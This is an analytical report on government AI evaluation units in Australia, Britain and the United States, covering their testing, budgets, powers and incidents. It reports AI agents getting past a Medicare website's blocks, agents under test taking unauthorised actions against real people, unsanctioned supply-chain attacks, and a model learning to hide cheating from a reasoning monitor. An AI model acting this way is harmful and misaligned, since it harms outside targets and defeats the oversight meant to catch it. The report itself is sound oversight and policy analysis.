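An AI tool that invents evidence is worse than no tool, even for reading documents, which looks like the easiest task. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, to read and summarise documents. The next month, staff told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist. In Australia, an academic noticed invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in a government report by the consulting firm Deloitte on an automated system that penalised jobseekers. Deloitte then disclosed that its staff had used an OpenAI model, and it agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its A$440,000 fee. The British asylum tool produced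 faulty summaries 9% of the time, which suggests that such errors aren't confined to careless users.

Evaluators now routinely use one model to grade another's answers, since a test may produce tens of thousands of them. Singapore's evaluation unit led a joint exercise that tested two models with published weights on more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. People and an AI model both graded the answers, and the full results, released in 2026, showed that the AI grader's reliability varied. An evaluation unit that checks its grader only in English could therefore report that a model is safe in Telugu when it isn't.

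Log analysis is probably the most useful way to monitor AI, though its value depends on what the logs contain. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported on an AI monitor that looked for cheating by a model on coding tasks. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. Developers usually don't share the full reasoning, so an outside overseer might get only a record of actions and have to rely on the less effective form of monitoring. The researchers also found that when they trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing down its intentions.

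More open-ended investigation is harder still. In July 2025, Anthropic published results for AI agents that tried to find a goal researchers had hidden in a model, a kind of audit that humans had done before. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many attempts, the rate rose to 42%. These figures are for older models, and current ones may well do better, but a success rate on planted goals doesn't establish how often the agents would find a real one.

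For now, a tool of this kind is useful for showing people where to look, but it can't rule out a problem. People also have to check its false alarms, as in mass screening. The best tools come from the developers under scrutiny. A regulator that uses OpenAI's model to read OpenAI's logs depends on the company for both the product and the check, so it should at least repeat the work with another developer's model.

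### What Australia did not see

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (still 18 June in San Francisco), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI was testing an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then turned to the Medicare site. The site blocked its access to some information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

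The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, and it could run commands on the server without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Nobody in the Australian government noticed the agent's activity.

OpenAI didn't notice either until it reviewed old runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by writing to an address the public can use to report security flaws. It said it had spent the time in between "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

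Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the email a day and a half later in a daily check of the inbox. By 15 September its staff had confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and taken the site offline. They had also informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body meant to understand such behaviour, did not hear about the incident until 19 September, after a minister's adviser texted Services Australia that day to ask whether anyone had told the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

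| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring of agents by OpenAI; better intrusion detection at Services Australia |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting incidents |
| From the email to the AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office | 9 days | A named contact, and a rule about whom to tell |

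A reporting deadline would have made the most certain difference. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of its record of 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner. The law's deadline and scope would matter, though. California's 15-day deadline applies to incidents involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a break-in at a statistics site would probably not count. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported mandatory reporting at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the firm had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

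But the longest part of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, and a duty to report can't apply until then. Log analysis is the useful component here, because OpenAI already had the logs but didn't examine them in time. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He called the attack "not super-sophisticated", which reflects poorly on the defences it got past. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that federal auditors had two years earlier found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to ANAO, the audit office.

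Testing the model just before its release would not have helped, because the agent broke in during an internal test of an unreleased model. A training run report of the kind Mulani and Whittlestone proposed might have helped a little. It would have shown officials which safeguards OpenAI had in place during its evaluations, and someone might have asked why an agent with fewer safeguards than usual had access to the open internet. But Mulani and Whittlestone designed those reports for the British government, so Australia would have learned the answer only if Britain had passed it on.

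The Australian government could not realistically do the log analysis itself. OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on a review in which its own models searched about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the A$29.9 million that Australia budgeted to set up its AI Safety Institute in about six weeks. A country of Australia's size can instead require developers to do the search, and can itself check a sample of the results and punish firms that don't look.

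On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists several of them, including "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. Another is to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The offence would give firms a reason to watch their agents, which was needed in the first 54 days. It could also make a firm's lawyers wary of reporting quickly and candidly, so the protection for disclosure would have to be strong enough to outweigh that.

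None of this is in force. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting requirements but set no duty or start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator would be able to fine firms that report late or refuse independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to do this work would come from.

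The government's behaviour fits parts of both arguments about states that need AI firms. Australia wants American developers to invest there, but a breach of its own systems made it much tougher on one of them. It was less willing to disclose its own side of the affair. In September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Two months later the government kept the review's findings secret, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security. His deputy said the report showed that the country's cyber agencies were among the best in the world, a claim outsiders can't check. The tabled emails became public because a senator asked for them.

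### The smaller units and their network

Several governments outside the largest AI powers have set up institutes, and Australia's is the newest. Most are small, and none of the six below can itself order a developer to hand over a model.

| Country | Founded | Host ministry | Legal power | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2024 | Economy, Trade and Industry, through its IT promotion agency | None | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming; joint tests |
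| Singapore | 2024 | Digital Development and Information; based at a university | None | Led joint tests in ten languages and of AI agents |
| South Korea | 2024 | Science and ICT, through a state research institute | None of its own; the ministry can investigate and fine under a 2026 law | Joint tests |
| Canada | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | None | Joint tests; otherwise mostly funds research |
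| India | 2025 | Electronics and Information Technology | None | Mainly university research projects, such as deepfake detection |
| Australia | 2026 | Industry, Science and Resources | None yet; bill planned for 2027 | Joint tests by officials before the institute opened |

Most of the host ministries are also responsible for helping their country's technology industry grow. This dual role matters more once the units' results can stop a sale than while they only publish guides and compare methods. Australia's plan would soon put its institute in that position, because the department that wants AI investment would employ the people who assess AI firms' models.

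All of the six except India were founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founders were the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, France and Kenya. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The members test the same models together and compare their methods. They began with Llama 3.1 405B and later tested whether AI agents might leak data or help with fraud. This gives a small unit access to language skills and test designs that it couldn't afford alone. The network has no power over developers, and its members have concentrated on how to measure models rather than on warning one another about incidents. A warning system would have helped Australia more in August 2026,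 but only if OpenAI had told at least one member what it had found.

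## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain coordinates the network and has its oldest evaluation unit. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, and soon put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. That November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

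The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants who answer to a minister. Its directors are Henry de Zoete, who once advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. It has no statute of its own and no regulatory powers, so it can't demand access to a model, order a developer to delay a release or fine anyone. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

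In 2025 the institute reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 but gave no yearly total. Money and an unusual mission have helped the institute hire people who could work for AI developers, including some who already had. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before joining.

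### How a test proceeds

The institute needs a developer's consent to test a model. The Indian Express reports that the major developers give it access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements. Politico reported in April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before launch. Later that year, the institute and its US counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

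The testers then choose what to look for. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) lists the early subjects: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models acting as agents, and the strength of safeguards. For chemistry and biology, the testers can ask the model questions and have experts grade the answers. For cyberattacks, they have the model try to hack a practice target, often with some safeguards turned off. To test the safeguards, they attack the version customers will get.

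The institute usually shows its results to the developer first. In the joint tests of 2024, the two institutes gave the developer their initial findings before launch and published a report afterwards. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had fixed some of them by changing its software and retraining its filters. This private reporting is probably the institute's most useful routine work, and the public hears about little of it.

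Ministers may be the next to see the institute's results. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, saw one set in November 2026 before the institute published it.

The institute publishes most of its findings on its own website, but no law protects its right to do so, and a minister could in principle overrule its directors. The testing agreements don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may ask for cuts to the findings, or how long the institute has promised to wait before publishing.

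### What the tests have found

The AI Security Institute published its broadest set of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025 after two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems.

- **Hacking:** On tasks suitable for an apprentice in computer security, models succeeded about half the time in 2025, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. One model tested in 2025 was the first to complete tasks that normally take an expert with ten years' experience.
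- **Biology:** With a model's help, people without training were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory procedure as people who had only the internet.
- **Safeguards:** Testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined. The effort varied enormously, though. For dangerous questions about biology, it took ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another, released six months later.
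- **Emotional use:** In a survey of about 2,000 British adults, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

The report didn't name the models, so readers, including a hospital choosing between the two, could not tell which developer's safeguards had lasted ten minutes. Anonymity makes it easier for developers to cooperate, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to put pressure on them. The institute had also withheld the names of the five models in its first technical results, in May 2024, and referred to them by colours instead. It has since published many results about named models.

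Its estimates have also quickly become outdated. The institute measures a model's "time horizon" for hacking, which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks the model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute said it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

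### What ten runs can show

The institute builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which separate hacking tasks can't show. These ranges are simulated computer networks in which an attacker must take many steps in the right order. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and the attack on it has 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

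The second version may not be twice as good, because the number of successes in ten runs depends partly on chance, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that may be biased. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes in ten independent runs is C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed.

This formula gives the exact 95% interval. For 3 successes, the lower limit is about 7%, the rate at which a model would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 65%, the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between them.

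| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 30 of 100 (invented) | 30% | 21–40% |
| 60 of 100 (invented) | 60% | 50–70% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. The versions had nine successes in 20 runs combined. If they were equally capable, chance alone would divide those nine at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence for it. With 100 runs each and the same success rates, the difference would have been clear.

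Ten runs are enough to answer a different question, which is whether the model can complete the attack at all. A single success settles that. Nor is a low rate very comforting, because an attacker can try again. Even if the true rate were only 7%, ten attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. (On a real network, a failed attempt might alert somebody. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.)

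Failures are less informative, because a model that failed all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. That isn't enough evidence to call it safe. The intervals also account only for chance variation between runs, not for the possibility that the simulated network was easier than real ones or that better tools would have helped the model.

### A harder range

The institute later built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) reports results for one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The small number of runs matters less here, because 12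 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74%.

The range had taken five months to build, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. De Zoete said the institute had expected its tests to last much longer. An evaluation unit can't keep replacing its tests at that rate for long. Once every new model solves the hardest test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and the unit has to build another while developers train the next generation.

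The institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is only partly convincing. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error started the models further inside the network than the researchers intended, though without login details. The range also had no human defenders, and the models had no cyber safeguards. The models might have done better with more time or better tools, but they might have done worse from the intended starting position. The institute disclosed the error and plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

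### The institute's own incident

Testing AI agents can endanger people outside the test. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents under test had been working on a hacking challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The institute had run the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later.

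Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that figure combines several models and doesn't describe any one of them. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some. The institute tested versions of both models that were not on sale, and it asked readers to interpret the incident with caution. That caution is fair with regard to customers, but it is no reassurance to the people the agents targeted.

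The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered their design. On 1 October, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access.

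On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software it gets from someone else. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

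### How Britain lost access, and got it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Anthropic had let US bodies test the model before the release but not the institute, which had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

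De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. His letter made the loss of access seem less like a snub to Britain, but he didn't say why Anthropic had limited the model to US organisations. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

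Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. According to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. A US official gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies," as quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

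The official also told Politico that the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless US officials had finished with that model first. In principle, the request only put Britain second in line, but the institute loses its chance to test a model before release if the developer launches it before Britain's turn. The institute could still use Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on, as any customer could, but not Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale.

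The loss did less immediate damage than it might have, because the institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests anyway. It could also still test models whose weights are public, which neither Anthropic nor the White House could prevent. It found that two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. With these models alone, the institute could have measured roughly what attackers would soon have, but it would have learned this months late and could not have helped a developer before launch.

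On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House had changed course after Narayan lobbied it. LBC also attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the White House request, but the request became public only weeks after that launch, and Anthropic has not confirmed the connection. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

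The agreement seems to have held so far for OpenAI. The company says the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in mid-November. The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. The institute has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and said it expected to test other developers' models in future.

The events of September showed that the institute needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government. Britain had planned for the chance that a developer might refuse, which is why ministers courted the developers. It had less protection against a foreign government that could ask developers to refuse. A British law could require firms that sell in Britain to submit their models, which would give the institute more leverage over a reluctant company. But the law would help little against a US order, because a developer facing both would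 probably obey its own government and keep the model out of Britain.

### The government's other interests

The department that houses the institute also promotes AI in Britain and wants to use it in public services. It has signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with three of the developers whose models the institute tests.

| Developer | Signed | Services and investment | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
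| Anthropic | February 2025 | Explore using Claude to improve public services | Continue working with the institute |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Explore uses in justice, defence and education, and investment in data centres | Share technical information with the institute |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Give British scientists early use of research tools; open an automated materials laboratory | Joint research with the institute, under its own memorandum |

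The first of these came out on the same day as the institute's new name. The government has since gone beyond exploring, and in January 2026 it chose Anthropic to build an assistant for jobseekers on its main website.

The British government also accepts help from AI developers. The October package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and HM Treasury said that OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits' face value is up to twice the public funding, though they cost the companies less than that to provide. In the same announcement, the government promised to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the institute tests both companies' models, and a minister would have to weigh a harsh finding against the gift.

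Britain's only major AI developer, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company, so the government has little reason to hide the faults of a national champion. Its main reasons to be lenient with developers are its hopes for investment, its plans for public services and, since September, its fear of losing access. Only an evaluation unit that relies on developers' consent has that last reason.

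The state also gains from the testing itself. The National Cyber Security Centre helps to design the ranges and uses the results to advise organisations. After the Zero Energy results, it warned that assessments of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which also breaks into foreign systems. Knowing early what a model can attack would help with that work too. There is no public evidence that the institute's results have been used this way, but the more useful they are to GCHQ, the harder it becomes for Britain to offend the firms that supply the models.

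### A change of name and remit

When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change" and presented the new name as part of a plan for growth.

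Critics thought the remit had changed a good deal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias out of it. The timing encouraged suspicion because three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at an international AI summit in Paris, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, had warned against excessive regulation.

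Both sides have a case. The institute had always spent most of its effort on dangerous capabilities, and no team needs to study everything. It has also continued to study some harms that have little to do with national security, such as emotional reliance on AI and persuasion by chatbots. But bias matters in the British state's own uses of AI, including face matching by the police and summaries of asylum interviews. Other bodies, such as the equality and data protection regulators, can investigate these uses. However, the country's best-equipped testers now concentrate on threats from criminals and hostile states, and the government has asked them to pay less attention to bias, a harm that it might itself cause.

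### Whether the government has softened or delayed a finding

No public evidence shows that the institute has softened or delayed a finding to please a developer or a minister, and some of its publications were unlikely to please either. It published the unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, three days after the reports that the White House wanted OpenAI to hold back models. It disclosed its own incident within a week, whereas OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell Australia about it. The institute has also named the models in its most alarming results about hacking.

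OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the first customers had the model for 25 days before the public learned how often it had attacked off-limits targets. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when the Zero Energy results appeared. The testers may have needed that time to check their work, or a developer may equally have asked for it, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the testing agreements. People outside the government also wouldn't know about a finding that the institute never published.

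The institute may also have reasons to sound alarming. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and put AI safety at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. He asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Zero Energy results came out the next day. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the letter called the pace of progress "highly uncertain", which suggests the institute wasn't only trying to frighten people. But Burnham had seen the results in advance, and they supported his argument. Alarming results also help the institute ask for money.

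TechUK, the trade body for British technology companies, had also requested the extra £120 million, and welcomed it in *Budget Bytes*. Firms may want a competent tester because customers trust products that have been independently examined. They may also want a tester without powers rather than a regulator. Burnham has asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they are free to decline. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thinks Britain could gain real leverage over AI by backing models with published weights and building far more data centres. Neither step would by itself give the institute a right to see the next version of Mythos.

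## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American evaluation unit is as old as the British one. During the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets measurement standards. Like NIST, the institute had no power to regulate companies. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that she left in February 2025, when the institute's direction under President Trump was still uncertain.

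Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025.

### What changed with the name

In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The work he then assigned to CAISI broke less with the past than this suggests, because CAISI would still write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and test models under voluntary agreements.

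The range of harms narrowed. In 2023 the Commerce Department had also wanted the institute to work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content and on the known impacts of AI. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also gave it tasks that have more to do with competition than with safety: comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore has to both test the models of American companies such as OpenAI and defend those companies against foreign regulators such as the EU.

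By October 2026 the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term for AI. The renaming changed almost nothing else. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed the unit's June 2025 tasks nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

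No statute established the unit, so a commerce secretary can easily rename it and rewrite its tasks, and could also close it. Members of Congress have proposed bills to give it a legal basis. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* calls it "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

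### The testing agreements

The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the older agreements had been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, but does not specify which terms had changed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

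Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. In one set of tests in 2026, CAISI used versions of three American models with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place. A model tested this way can refuse a task it is able to do, so its score may understate its abilities.

Lutnick assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also support testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. They can judge things that NIST's staff can't, such as whether an answer about nuclear materials would help somebody build a weapon. The taskforce also gives agencies that use AI a regular way to tell the testers what they have learned, which the complementarity argument requires. But it involves intelligence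 users in the testing, and they have an interest in unrepaired flaws.

The agreements have led to security fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. As in Britain, the public learns about such work mainly when a developer chooses to disclose it.

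It can't learn much from the agreements either. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI removed the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the removal (Khanna, 2026). No answer seems to be public.

### How CAISI tested a Chinese model

Most of the model evaluations CAISI has published since it was renamed are of Chinese models. One of the most detailed is the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a company in Beijing, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set the model up properly.

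| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks | 21% | 41% | 38% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve 285 difficult hacking puzzles | 39% | 71% | 48% | 66% |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another programming language | 42% | 78% | 61% | 80% |
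| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 75% | 81% | 87% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91% | 96% | 91% | 93% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in science, and all four scored at least 95% on three mathematics tests, but it was far behind in hacking. In programming, GPT-5.5 led it by 6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. SWE-bench Verified is public, so its problems may have been in the models' training data, while CAISI wrote PortBench and has kept it private. The gap may be wider on PortBench because GLM-5.2 had seen more of the public problems, or just because PortBench is harder and separates strong models better. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right without access to PortBench.

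CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to reduce these results to one number. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, the odds that a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* are 10^((*a* − *d*)/400). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it succeeds about 91% of the time.

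CAISI then looked for older American models with similar scores. GLM-5.2 scored about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as well in hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Although the lag in hacking was only four months, American models had improved so quickly that Mythos Preview earned more than two and a half times GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. The overall lag of six months is an average across subjects, with GLM-5.2 nearly level in some and far behind in others.

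The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no such purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI also tried to hijack the model with 31 publicly known attacks that hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents it had to read, but none of them worked.

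This comparison has two weaknesses. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed wrong answer counted against a model as much as a detailed correct one. And CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, but did not test the service that Z.ai sells, which may have its own filters. The comparison is fair for judging what an attacker could do with downloaded weights, since an attacker wouldn't add filters. It is less useful to a company choosing between Z.ai's service and OpenAI's.

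### Safety or trade policy

CAISI's choice of Chinese models has an innocent explanation. The strongest models with published weights are Chinese, and CAISI can test such models without anyone's permission and without owing their developers confidentiality. These models are also a real safety concern, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

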